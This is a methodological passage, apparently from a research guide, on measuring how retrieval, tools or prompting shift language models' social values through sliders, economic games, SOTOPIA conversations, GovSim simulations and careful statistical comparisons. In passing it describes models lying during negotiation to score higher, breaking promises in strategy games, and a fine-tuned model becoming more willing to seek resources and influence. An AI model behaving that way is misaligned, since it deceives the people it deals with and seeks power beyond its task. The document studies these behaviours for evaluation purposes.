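Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used the slider to test how well a language model could act on a value assigned in its prompt. They had the model describe a person with altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive values, and then told it to pretend to be that person. In one version, the model also wrote itself a goal for the task. The model then chose one of nine points on each line.

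The study covered eight models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, with ten trials per condition. The score was 60 minus the difference in degrees between the model's angle and the target angle for the assigned value. GPT-4 conformed best, and the models generally conformed better to prosocial and altruistic values than to individualistic and competitive ones.

These models are now outdated, but the method is easy to adapt. In its current form, it measures how well a model plays a role. A model that scores 45° when instructed to be prosocial might score 10° without the instruction. The scoring also doesn't show the direction of a change, because models at 35° and 55° both get 50 points when the target is 45°.

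To measure a default orientation, a researcher can keep the six items and remove the assigned value, the role and the goal. The bare model and the augmented model get the same neutral instruction to choose how to divide some coins with another person. The result is the difference between their angles in degrees, and neither angle is compared with a target. The order of the options should vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed order, so a model that always answered "A" would have scored 30.5° and been classified as prosocial.

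The researcher should also check that the model doesn't confuse its own payoff with the other person's. In Zhang and colleagues' sample transcript, a model playing an altruist chose 85:50 in the first item, which gave it 85 coins and the other person 50, although it could have chosen 85 for both. It explained that it was giving 85 coins to the other participant and keeping 50, and this mistake lowered its angle. In Murphy and colleagues' paper version, respondents mark a point on the line and then write down both payoffs, which catches such errors. A model could likewise state both payoffs in words after each choice.

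Ten trials may be too few to detect a modest shift. If a model's angle varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10°, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of 4.5°, so a shift of less than about 9° could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs per model, that margin shrinks to about 3°.

### Familiar tests and imaginary money

The standard questionnaires are probably in language models' training data, as Han and colleagues note, so models may repeat answers they have learned. At least two of the five questionnaire prompts in *Knowing But Not Doing* also mentioned Schwartz by name, which made the questionnaire easier to recognize. The Reddit posts on which the paper based its scenarios may also have been in the training data.

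This matters less for a value shift than for a single score, because the bare model and the augmented model have the same training. The exception is when the addition gives the augmented model access to the test. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* collects four of the questionnaires in many languages, with instructions for coding the answers. A model with web search could find it and look up which items measure which value, so the researcher would need to block such pages or inspect the search logs. The slider's items are also public, but they are easy to disguise. For example, the researcher can multiply every payoff by 3 and get the same angle by subtracting 150 instead of 50 when scoring.

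The lack of real stakes is harder to fix. Murphy and colleagues drew participants by lottery and carried out one of each winner's decisions, which paid the winners 81.70 Swiss francs on average. The Dutch panel divided imaginary money. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite a study in which people's angles measured a week apart correlated at 0.75 without payment but only 0.35 with it, so stakes may matter even for people. A language model has no use for coins, real or imaginary, so it loses nothing by giving them away, and a high angle may only reflect what it has learned about how generous people answer.

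In many social decisions, the model has no share of its own to give up. The assistant that divides €9,000 between Amira, Ben and Chen receives none of the money, so its angle on the slider is weak evidence of whether it would take Chen's illness into account.

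## Measuring values in games, conversations and shared tasks

When the assistant divides the €9,000 bonus, Amira, Ben and Chen can't reject the split, return a favour or refuse to deal with the assistant again. The slider has the same limitation, because the other person only receives money. A test of trust, reciprocity or cooperation needs another party whose response affects the outcome.

Economic games are the simplest tests of this kind. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, describe four features a game can have. If a player can exploit someone without consequences, its choice can show how much it cares about others unconditionally. If it can react to what another player did, it may be kind only to those who were kind first. If the game continues, it may have to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. If the outcome depends on choices it can't see, its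 own choice also reflects what it expects others to do. Many games have more than one of these features, which makes a single choice hard to interpret.

### Five economic games

In the **dictator game**, one player (the dictator) receives an amount e, gives any part of it, g, to a recipient who has no say, and keeps e − g. According to Thielmann and colleagues, people give 30% on average, and around a third of them give nothing. A gift suggests some concern for the recipient. But the total is fixed, so the game can't test whether the dictator would give up money to make the total larger. A variant that triples every gift can test this.

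In the **ultimatum game**, the proposer offers g out of e, and both players get nothing if the recipient rejects the offer. A proposer who offers €5 out of €10 may want a fair split or may just expect a lower offer to be rejected. If the same model gives only €1 in the dictator game, it probably offered most of the €5 to avoid rejection. A recipient who rejects €1 gives up that euro to deprive the proposer of €9, out of either spite or a sense of fairness. Accepting reveals less, since a greedy recipient and a forgiving one would both accept.

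**Third-party punishment** adds an observer to the dictator game. Suppose the observer has €5 and can pay €1 to take €3 from a dictator who kept everything. The observer has lost nothing and gains nothing by paying, so a payment suggests it cares about the norm of sharing. It might also pay because it dislikes having less than the dictator, or because the instructions offer no other action. An observer that doesn't pay may be indifferent to the unfairness or unwilling to hurt anyone.

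In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Thielmann and colleagues' example, each gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets 1. A player gets 2 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation in a single round suggests concern for the other player, but defection could come from selfishness or from an expectation that the other player will defect.

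The **public goods game** extends this conflict to a group. Four players each have 10 units and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who contributes gᵢ gets

uᵢ = 10 − gᵢ + 0.5 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

Each unit contributed returns 0.5 to its giver and 2 to the whole group. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 25, and the others end with 15. A player who contributes everything while the others contribute nothing ends with 5, and the others end with 15.

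### Three reasons to contribute nothing

Selfishness is one explanation if an augmented model contributes 0 units. Contributing a unit lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.5, so an agent that puts weight w on others' payoffs contributes if 1.5w > 0.5, or w > 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 4, so w must exceed 1/2. An agent with w = 0.4 would contribute in this game and defect in the prisoner's dilemma without any change of values.

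Distrust is another explanation. An agent may want to match what the others contribute, so if it expects them to contribute nothing, it will contribute nothing too. Distrust alone would not stop an agent that simply weighs payoffs, because the threshold of 1/3 doesn't depend on what the others contribute.

The model may also treat the task as a game to win. For each unit it contributes, it loses 0.5 and every other player gains 0.5, so it falls one unit further behind each of them. A model that takes the word "game" to mean it should beat the others will keep everything, even if it would pay its share of a real repair bill.

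A researcher can separate these explanations with a few more questions. If the model learns that the other three players have each contributed 10, it should contribute if it is distrustful but not if it is selfish. Thielmann and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma that can identify a competitive agent. It adds a third option that lowers the player's own payoff but lowers the other player's even more, so a selfish agent has no reason to choose it.

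The researcher can also replace the game with a story about four neighbours and a repair fund, but it is easy to change the payoffs by accident in doing so. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) reports a false positive rate as high as 0.85 in judging whether scenarios had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. It is therefore safer to state the payoffs in the story and have the model repeat them.

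### Social conditions to vary

A model's choice may depend on its relationship with the other party, their relative power, the stakes, whether anyone is watching, whether they will meet again, and whether the other party is a person or a model. Retrieval, tools or prompting could change the model's behaviour under one of these conditions but not another, so averaging across conditions could hide the effect.

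The effect of a relationship on a model's behavior is hard to isolate. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had models play characters who were family, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances or strangers. Friends could see each other's whole profile except for secrets, while strangers saw none of it. Changing strangers into friends therefore also gave the model more information. A cleaner test would show the same profile in both conditions and change only the sentence about the relationship.

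Moving from the ultimatum game to the dictator game changes the balance of power, because the recipient can no longer reject the offer. The stakes depend on the source of the money as well as the amount. Thielmann and colleagues report that dictators give substantially less when they have earned the money they are dividing. Researchers can vary observation by telling the model that its choice will be public or private. People still give something when not even the experimenter can link them to their choices.

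Repeating a game gives selfish players a reason to cooperate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a tournament of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner, "tit for tat", cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tewolde and Zhang (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in single rounds, with or without reasoning. They also tested repetition, reputation systems, mediators and contracts, and found mediators and contracts the most effective.

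But cooperation under a contract is weak evidence of concern for others. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector give 3 to the other player. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 4 instead of 7, while cooperating yields 5. Against a defector, cooperating now yields 4 and defecting yields 3. Cooperating is better in both cases, so even an agent with w = 0 should cooperate.

A player's choice also depends on what it believes about its partner. In *The added value of perceived values*, people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma if they learned that their partner prioritized self-transcendence values. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde points to follow-up work on whether signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. A retrieved document that describes the partner could therefore change a model's choice without changing its values.

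Six conditions with two settings each make 64 combinations, so running each of the two models 100 times in every combination would take 12,800 runs. It makes more sense to test one or two conditions that the addition is likely to affect. If the addition is a retrieved document about workplace hierarchy, for example, power would be the obvious choice.

### Value conflicts in cooperative scenarios

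Games measure concern for payoffs, but they don't show how a model weighs, say, tradition against independence when it works with others. In *CoopValue*, Tang and Yeh (2026) built 1,778 scenarios that cover every pairwise conflict among Schwartz's ten values. The scenarios involve three kinds of cooperation: reciprocal, where each side helps the other; coopetitive, where partners also compete; and altruistic, where one side helps without expecting a return. Tang and Yeh tested how the value preferences of 24 models from eight families varied between these contexts. They conclude that tests of value preferences should be interactive and sensitive to context.

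Ten values make 45 pairs, and three kinds of cooperation bring the total to 135 combinations. If the scenarios are spread evenly, each combination has about 13. With 13 yes-or-no choices, a preference of 50% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, so conclusions about a whole value or kind of cooperation are far more reliable than conclusions about a single combination.

Some of the 45 pairs contain values that are neighbours in Schwartz's circle and hardly conflict, such as power and achievement. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses only 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of the circle, such as power and universalism. Opposite pairs are better for detecting a value shift.

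Researchers who use Tang and Yeh's scenarios to test whether retrieval, tools or prompting change a model's values should report the results for each kind of cooperation separately. If a retrieved essay made a model favour power in coopetitive scenarios and benevolence in altruistic ones, the two changes could cancel out in an average across all the scenarios.

### Scoring open conversations

A conversation has no fixed list of options, so someone has to judge what happened. In SOTOPIA, two characters with private goals talk for up to 20 turns. One might want to buy an antique chair for $80 while the other wants to sell it for $90. A judge then rates each character on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues had both GPT-4 and people rate 200 conversations, and calculated how closely the ratings agreed when models played the characters:

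| Dimension | Range | Correlation between GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
| Relationship with the other character | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
| Gaining new knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

The overall score is the average of the seven dimensions, and it mostly reflects social skill. Suppose an augmented model gets the chair for less by lying about a cheaper one elsewhere. If the lie raises its goal score by 2 and lowers its score for social rules by 1, the overall score still rises by 0.14, so a study of values should report the dimensions separately.

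GPT-4 agreed least with people on secrets and joint second-least on social rules, where it was often too lenient. This may be partly because violations were rare. All four models averaged between −0.07 and −0.11 on social rules, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation. *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of social life with newer models, had almost no violations in the sample that people checked, so agreement on social rules was uninformative there too. Scenarios therefore need to give the model a reason to break a rule.

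Errors that affect both models equally cancel out of a value shift, but an addition may change how easily the judge notices a violation. Suppose both models break a promise in 30 of 100 conversations. If the judge detects 60% of the broken promises in the bare model's blunt replies but only 40% in the augmented model's longer, more polite ones, it will report 18 for the bare model and 12 for the augmented one. The augmented model will look more honest even though both broke the same number of promises.

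Model judges may be more accurate when they are asked narrower questions. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), which tests how models handle private information in groups, the judge receives a list of who knows each fact and how sensitive it is. Two co-authors checked its decisions on 30 transcripts and found 94.7% correct. On broader judgments, people often disagree with each other too. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.586 between a model judge's counts of uncollaborative behaviours and people's counts, which was comparable to the agreement among the people.

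Using several judges reduces random error, but *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) warns that it doesn't remove biases the judges share. A judge that labels values needs a further check. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues that researchers should first establish whether a model can recognize a value in ordinary language. If the judge tends to mistake benevolence for universalism, it could report a shift between the two when only the wording has changed.

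*SocialGym* (2026) replaces the judge with the rules of 22 games, whose outcomes a program can check. In 15,501 comparisons between players, a model judge gave the higher score to the player with the higher reward 92.5% of the time, or 81.0% when the goal dimension was excluded. The judge could see in the transcript who had won, so this agreement probably overstates its skill. It also didn't count deception within a game as breaking social rules. Game rewards are a good check on success, but a model could earn them honestly or dishonestly.

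### The simulated partner

In most of these tests, the partner is also a language model, and its faults affect the score of the model being tested. Zhou and colleagues found that weak partners lowered the scores of stronger ones. In one conversation, GPT-4 failed to find a mutual friend because Llama-2 repeatedly failed to answer its questions.

Simulated partners also differ from people. In the 20 hardest SOTOPIA tasks, people wrote 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 wrote 45.5. As a buyer with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by bidding the full $454, while people started around $400. GPT-4 is an old model, but any simulated partner could be unusually easy to bargain with. An augmented model that exploits such a partner might not treat a person the same way.

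The bare and the augmented model should face the same partner, with the same version and instructions. Even then, the partner's replies will differ once the two models write different messages. A scripted partner removes this difference, but its replies sometimes don't fit the conversation. Running the test with both kinds of partner would show how much of a shift depends on the partner's reactions.

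### Simulated societies and early choices

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which extends these problems to a group. In one scenario, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses. When the lake is full, the group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, without reducing the stock.

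Piatti and colleagues score each simulation on how many of 12 months the resource survives, the total catch, how efficiently the group uses the resource, how equally it divides the catch, and how often agents take too much. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across three scenarios. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined the group, that share fell to 33.3%. With 15 runs in each condition, this is a drop from 8 runs to 5, which could easily be chance. The fall in the equality score from 94.4 to 71.7 is stronger evidence that the newcomer changed how the group behaved.

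A group can also destroy its resource through poor planning. Survival improved when Piatti and colleagues prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this prompt also stated the largest catch that would not shrink the stock. The improvement may therefore have come from either this useful fact or the moral idea.

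One early choice can determine the rest of a simulation. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in the first month, and every other catch is 10 tons. The first month's total is 60 tons, so 40 remain and double to 80. The second month's catch of 50 leaves 30, which double to 60, and the third month's catch of 50 leaves 10, which double to 20. In the fourth month, the agents take the last 20 tons and the lake collapses. Without the extra 10 tons in the first month, the lake would have lasted indefinitely.

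Survival time is therefore a poor measure of the size of a value shift. A better method is to record the augmented model's first catch, before the other agents have reacted, and then have both models continue from identical histories. Each simulation should count as one observation, because the 60 catches that five agents make over 12 months are not independent.

Later projects study this spread directly. *ValueFlow* changes the values of one agent and measures how far the values of others drift, separating an agent's susceptibility from the effects of the system's structure. *Human Values Matter* varies how common a value is in a simulated community and finds that several values strongly affect its collective behaviour. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim to self-governance. These designs can show how a value shift would affect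 a group, but a group's behaviour is weaker evidence of its agents' values, because greed, distrust or bad arithmetic could each cause the same collapse.

### Shared tasks

Success in a shared task is also ambiguous, because two agents may finish a report by helping each other or by one doing all the work. *COOP²* (2026) criticizes current evaluations for mostly treating cooperation as an implicit part of final success. Researchers interested in values should also record who shared information, who took on unpleasant work and who helped without benefiting themselves. When agents have tools, researchers can score the agents' actions too, as Dong and colleagues do.

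Another measure is whether a model keeps its promises, which a program can check against its later moves. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, 2026) collected over 16,000 private conversations and 150,000 player actions from more than 1,100 games of conquest. If an augmented model breaks more promises than the bare model, researchers should check its instructions before concluding that its values have changed, because a model told to win may treat betrayal as part of the game.

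The table below matches common questions about a model's social values to an instrument and a check on the result.

| Question | Instrument | Check |
|---|---|---|
| How much will it give up for someone who can't respond? | Dictator game or slider | Have it state both payoffs |
| Is its generosity strategic? | Ultimatum and dictator games | Compare the offer with the gift |
| Will it contribute to a group? | Public goods game | Vary what the others have contributed |
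| Does it return good or bad treatment? | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Use a scripted partner |
| Will it pay to enforce fairness for others? | Third-party punishment | Offer an alternative, such as compensating the victim |
| Which values win when it works with others? | Tang and Yeh's scenarios | Report each kind of cooperation separately |
| How does it treat people while pursuing a goal? | Zhou and colleagues' conversations | Compare the judge with people for both models |
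| Does it protect private information? | Group conversations from *SOTOPIA-TOM* | Give the judge a list of who may know what |
| Will it preserve a shared resource? | Piatti and colleagues' simulation | Test whether it can calculate the sustainable catch |
| Does it do its share of joint work? | Shared task with a full log | Record help and workload as well as success |

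## Designing a fair comparison between the bare and the augmented model

Even a well-chosen instrument can show a misleading value shift if the bare and augmented models differ in more than the addition being tested. Suppose a company wants to know whether its search system makes an assistant less considerate towards staff. A researcher writes 40 workplace scenarios, each with a prosocial and a self-serving option, and compares the assistant's choices with and without retrieved management articles. But the version with retrieval might also run on a newer model, have a much longer prompt, or give answers that the scoring program misreads. A careful design removes or measures these differences.

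### The model version and its settings

Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so two conditions that use the same model name may run on different weights. The researcher should request a dated version where available, and run the conditions in mixed order so that an unannounced update affects all of them. The server can also affect results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how extra training changed two small open models, and found that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

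The software between the researcher and the model can matter much more. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine language models 18 dilemmas with two options each. When they used Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's command-line program instead of its API, the probability of choosing a given option changed by 0.31 on average, and the favoured option changed in four dilemmas. For GPT-5.5, one change of software shifted the probability by only 0.008, but another shifted it by about 0.25. Hidden instructions may be part of the cause, since adding a typical agent-style system prompt to API requests changed the probabilities by 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5.

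A bare model in a chat window is a poor comparison for an augmented model in an agent program. Both should run in the same harness, with the addition switched off for the bare model.

The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to reduce noise, unless zero is the setting under study. At temperature zero, a model gives its most likely answer every time. If retrieval lowers the probability of the prosocial option from 0.95 to 0.55, the model's answers stay the same, but a smaller drop from 0.55 to 0.45 switches the model from always choosing that option to never choosing it.

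### The same items and one addition at a time

Every condition should use the same scenarios, wording, answer format and surrounding task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models and found that their preferences shifted substantially with the task, such as writing a news article or a video script. If the model has to write "a report based on these articles" in the retrieval condition but make a decision in the bare condition, the two conditions differ in the task as well as the articles.

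Augmenting a model often adds several things at once. A retrieval system may add documents, an instruction to rely on them and a request for citations. The instruction alone could make a model more deferential, so the bare model should get it too, worded to make sense without documents ("use any articles provided"). Tools add both a description in the prompt and the ability to act, and a condition with the description but no working tool separates their effects. In the information test, the bare model gets the retrieved facts as plain sentences, which separates the effect of the facts from that of the rest of the retrieval system.

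### Control text

Control text is irrelevant text of the same length and format as the retrieved text. The researcher tests the model in three conditions: bare, with control text, and with relevant documents. The control-text effect is the difference between the first and second conditions, and the content effect is the difference between the second and third. The two effects add up to the total shift from the bare model to the model with relevant documents.

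Irrelevant text can have a large effect. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model saw several proposed solutions before it answered a problem. When the solutions were for unrelated problems, its accuracy was 16.4 percentage points lower than with no solutions. Accuracy was only 4.5 points higher with solutions to the right problem than with unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the unrelated solutions as a control, researchers could easily have blamed the whole loss on bad advice in the relevant ones.

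In the same experiment, the model gave 192 wrong answers after seeing unrelated solutions as control text, and 104 of them matched an answer in those solutions. Control text for social decisions should therefore contain no recommendations, shares of money or examples of how people treat each other that the model could copy. Kaplan had a related problem when he replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto. Most of the answers were then about the trip, so he discarded this version.

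Keeping the text short doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text lowered a model's internal score for the correct answer, and the effect levelled off at about 50 tokens. Blank or hidden text can't replace readable filler. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model scored 59.1% on a multiple-choice knowledge test without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of readable neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of white space. Hiding the filler from the model while keeping the gap it occupied also reduced accuracy, probably because models never see such gaps in training.

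*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) matches length by repeating a neutral text until it has as many words as the original. This is simple and exact, but repeated text doesn't resemble a set of search results. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) stays closer to the original format. It studies how a risk disclosure in a company's financial filing affects a model's investment judgment, and compares the disclosure with five neutral passages of equal length in the same place. Using several passages matters because any single one might be slanted.

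For the 40 workplace scenarios, the control text could come from the same company's documents and have the same number of chunks and the same kind of titles and source lines, but cover printer maintenance, parking and invoice formats.

### Crossing the additions

Many products combine retrieval, tools and reasoning, and the effect of one may depend on the others. Testing every combination of the three, each switched on or off, takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. With 40 scenarios and ten draws per scenario in each condition, that is 3,200 answers. If retrieval has three settings (none, control text and relevant documents), the test needs 12 conditions and 4,800 answers.

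An interaction is a difference between two effects. If the articles lower the share of prosocial choices by 0.08 without reasoning and by 0.02 with it, the interaction is 0.06. Testing each addition only on its own would miss this.

The effect of one change to a model can depend heavily on another setting. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice declined opportunities to gain resources or influence 30.4 percentage points less often than the other version. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, which could be chance. Testing only one of these settings would have missed how much the effect depended on reasoning.

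Interactions are also harder to detect than simple effects. If two effects each have a standard deviation of 0.20 across scenarios and vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.28. Detecting an interaction then takes twice as many scenarios as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

A setting that allows reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model reasons. Won and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, even at maximum effort, reasoned before only 127 of 720 answers and never reasoned on nine of the 18 dilemmas. The researcher should record how often the model reasoned, but still compare all runs with the setting on against all runs with it off. Comparing only the runs in which the model reasoned would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of the kind of dilemma that triggers it.

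### Refusals and unreadable answers

The researcher should draw several answers to each scenario in every condition and save the full text, because some replies will contain no choice. Through the API, Opus refused to choose in 74 of Won and colleagues' 720 draws, sometimes with the explanation that a single letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. In another run, it refused 85 times without an agent-style system prompt and never with one. An addition that comes with such a prompt can therefore change which answers are available to count.

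Suppose the bare model gives 72 prosocial and 28 self-serving answers out of 100, and the augmented model gives 52 prosocial answers, 28 self-serving answers and 20 refusals. Dropping the refusals gives the augmented model a prosocial share of 65%. If every refusal replaced a prosocial answer, the share without refusals would have been 72%, the same as the bare model's, and the model's preferences may not have changed. If every refusal replaced a self-serving answer, the share would have been 52%. It is best to report refusals as a separate outcome, along with the range of 52% to 72%.

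Scoring programs can also record choices the model didn't make. Won and colleagues' first program accepted an A or B from anywhere in a reply. For one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", but the program recorded them as choices. Because Won and colleagues had kept the full replies, they could later correct the mistake by counting a reply as a choice only if it began with A or B.

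The comparison should also keep a separate count of responses that reach the token limit before giving an answer. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical answers in a model's prompt, this happened on 55 of 790 test questions. With correct answers in the prompt, the model answered every question.

### Position lock

When researchers put each option first in half of the draws, a model that always answers A chooses the prosocial option exactly 50% of the time, just like a model with no preference. Won and colleagues call this repetition of one letter "position lock". On one dilemma, Opus answered B in all 40 draws, 20 in each order, and scored 0.50.

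They summarized each model with an index of how concentrated its choices were:

extremity = mean over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of draws in which the model chose a given side. The index is 1 if the model chooses the same side of each dilemma in every draw and 0 if it splits evenly on every dilemma. Researchers may read a low score as a sign of mild or balanced values.

Across the nine models, extremity correlated at −0.986 with the share of dilemmas on which a model mostly gave the same letter in both orders. Won and colleagues don't treat this as a discovery, because the two measures are linked by their definitions. A dilemma on which the model mostly repeats the same letter adds almost nothing to extremity, so a model that does this on 60% of the dilemmas can reach only about 0.4.

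Won and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from measuring the same models again. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an extremity of 0.06 and was locked on all 18 dilemmas. When they used its API and allowed it to reason, its extremity rose to 0.63 and it was locked on only four. Opus's extremity rose from 0.34 to 0.64, and it went from being locked on 11 dilemmas to four.

It is less clear how much of this was due to reasoning. Opus's index had already reached 0.66 through the API with reasoning off, so the change of software explains the rise. Allowing reasoning then reduced the number of locked dilemmas from seven to four but didn't raise the index further. DeepSeek's software and reasoning setting changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Won and colleagues claim that the earlier scores didn't measure values, but they don't claim that the later scores are the models' true values.

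Their diagnostic has five steps:

1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. For each question, check whether the most common letter is the same in both orders.
3. Report the share of such questions next to the index.
4. Compare this share with what chance would produce, and don't interpret a low index until position lock has been ruled out.
5. If there is substantial lock, also report the index for the unlocked questions alone.

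The comparison with chance matters because an indifferent model will sometimes favour the same letter in both orders. With 20 draws per order, such a model has a 0.412 probability of a majority for A, the same for B, and a 0.176 probability of a tie. The same letter therefore wins in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or on about six of 18 dilemmas. Sonnet favoured the same letter in both orders on nine dilemmas, which is too close to six to establish a lock.

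With five draws per order there are no ties, and the figure rises to one half. A study with only ten draws per scenario could instead count the scenarios in which all ten answers have the same letter. An indifferent model would produce this result in only 0.2% of scenarios, but the stricter rule misses scenarios where a model favors one letter without always choosing it.

Position lock can also look like a change in values. Suppose the bare model makes the prosocial choice 72% of the time, and a long prompt makes it answer with a fixed letter in a fifth of the scenarios. If those scenarios are typical and the fixed letter marks the prosocial option in half of them, the prosocial share falls to 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.676. The drop of 4.4 percentage points comes entirely from scenarios where the model's answers no longer depend on the options, but it could be mistaken for a shift toward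 selfishness.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher runs the 40 workplace scenarios with ten draws in each of three conditions. The prosocial share is 0.72 for the bare model, 0.66 with control text and 0.58 with relevant articles.

For each of the 40 scenarios, the researcher subtracts the prosocial share in one condition from the share in the other. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 in every comparison, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.20 / √40 = 0.032. A 95% interval then extends 2.02 standard errors, or 0.064, on each side of the mean.

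| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift (relevant articles minus bare) | −0.14 | −0.204 to −0.076 |
| Content effect (relevant articles minus control text) | −0.08 | −0.144 to −0.016 |
| Control-text effect (control text minus bare) | −0.06 | −0.124 to 0.004 |

Without the control text, the researcher would have attributed a drop of 14 percentage points to the articles' content. The best estimate of the content effect is 8 points. The other 6 points could be chance, because the interval for the control-text effect just includes zero. That isn't a reason to add them to the content effect.

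Miller recommends paired differences because almost any model chooses prosocially in some scenarios, and subtracting the two shares within each scenario removes the variation they have in common. Suppose the scenarios' prosocial shares have a standard deviation of 0.31 for the bare model and 0.37 with relevant articles. Treating the two sets of shares as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.076 instead of 0.032, and the interval for the total shift would include zero.

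The same quantities show how many scenarios a study needs. To detect a true shift of size δ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. Detecting a shift of 0.05 therefore requires 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0025, or about 125 scenarios. With 40 scenarios, the smallest shift that the study would detect 80% of the time is about 0.09. If the true content effect is 0.08, a study of this size would miss it about three times in ten.

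### Why scenarios are the sample

The example has 400 answers per condition, but its sample size is 40, the number of scenarios. The researcher wants to know how the articles affect workplace decisions in general, and the 40 scenarios represent all the others the assistant might face. Asking about one scenario 400 times would give a precise estimate for that scenario but almost no information about the rest.

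Miller's formula for the variance of the mean difference makes the limit explicit:

variance = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

n is the number of scenarios and K is the number of draws per scenario. ω² is the variance of the true effect across scenarios, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between draws in the two conditions. Suppose ω² is 0.016 and σ_A² and σ_B² are 0.12 each. With K = 10, the bracket is 0.016 + 0.012 + 0.012 = 0.04, and its square root is the standard deviation of 0.20 in the example.

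Ten times as many draws per scenario would reduce the standard error from 0.032 to 0.021, and no number of draws could bring it below 0.020. Ten times as many scenarios would require the same total number of draws and reduce the standard error to 0.010.

The scenarios also need to be independent of each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 math problems and measured how much a model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when the set had ten variants each of ten templates.

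A common approximation for this loss is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per source and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 40 workplace scenarios were ten stories with four versions each and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the scenarios would carry as much information as 16 independent ones. Qiu found that the approximation underestimated the loss on the math problems, partly because it doesn't account for how the problems were selected. In two of his tests, Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and treated the questions as the sample, because treating every paraphrase as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

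Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas for confidence intervals, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, often greatly understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. Using a multiplier of 2.02 in the example, instead of the usual 1.96, corrects only part of this error.

Comparing two runs of the bare model tests whether the intervals account for variation between draws. When Kaplan did this for 40 versions of his models, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of them, as expected by chance. This test can't show whether the scenarios represent real decisions.

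### Showing that a shift is negligible

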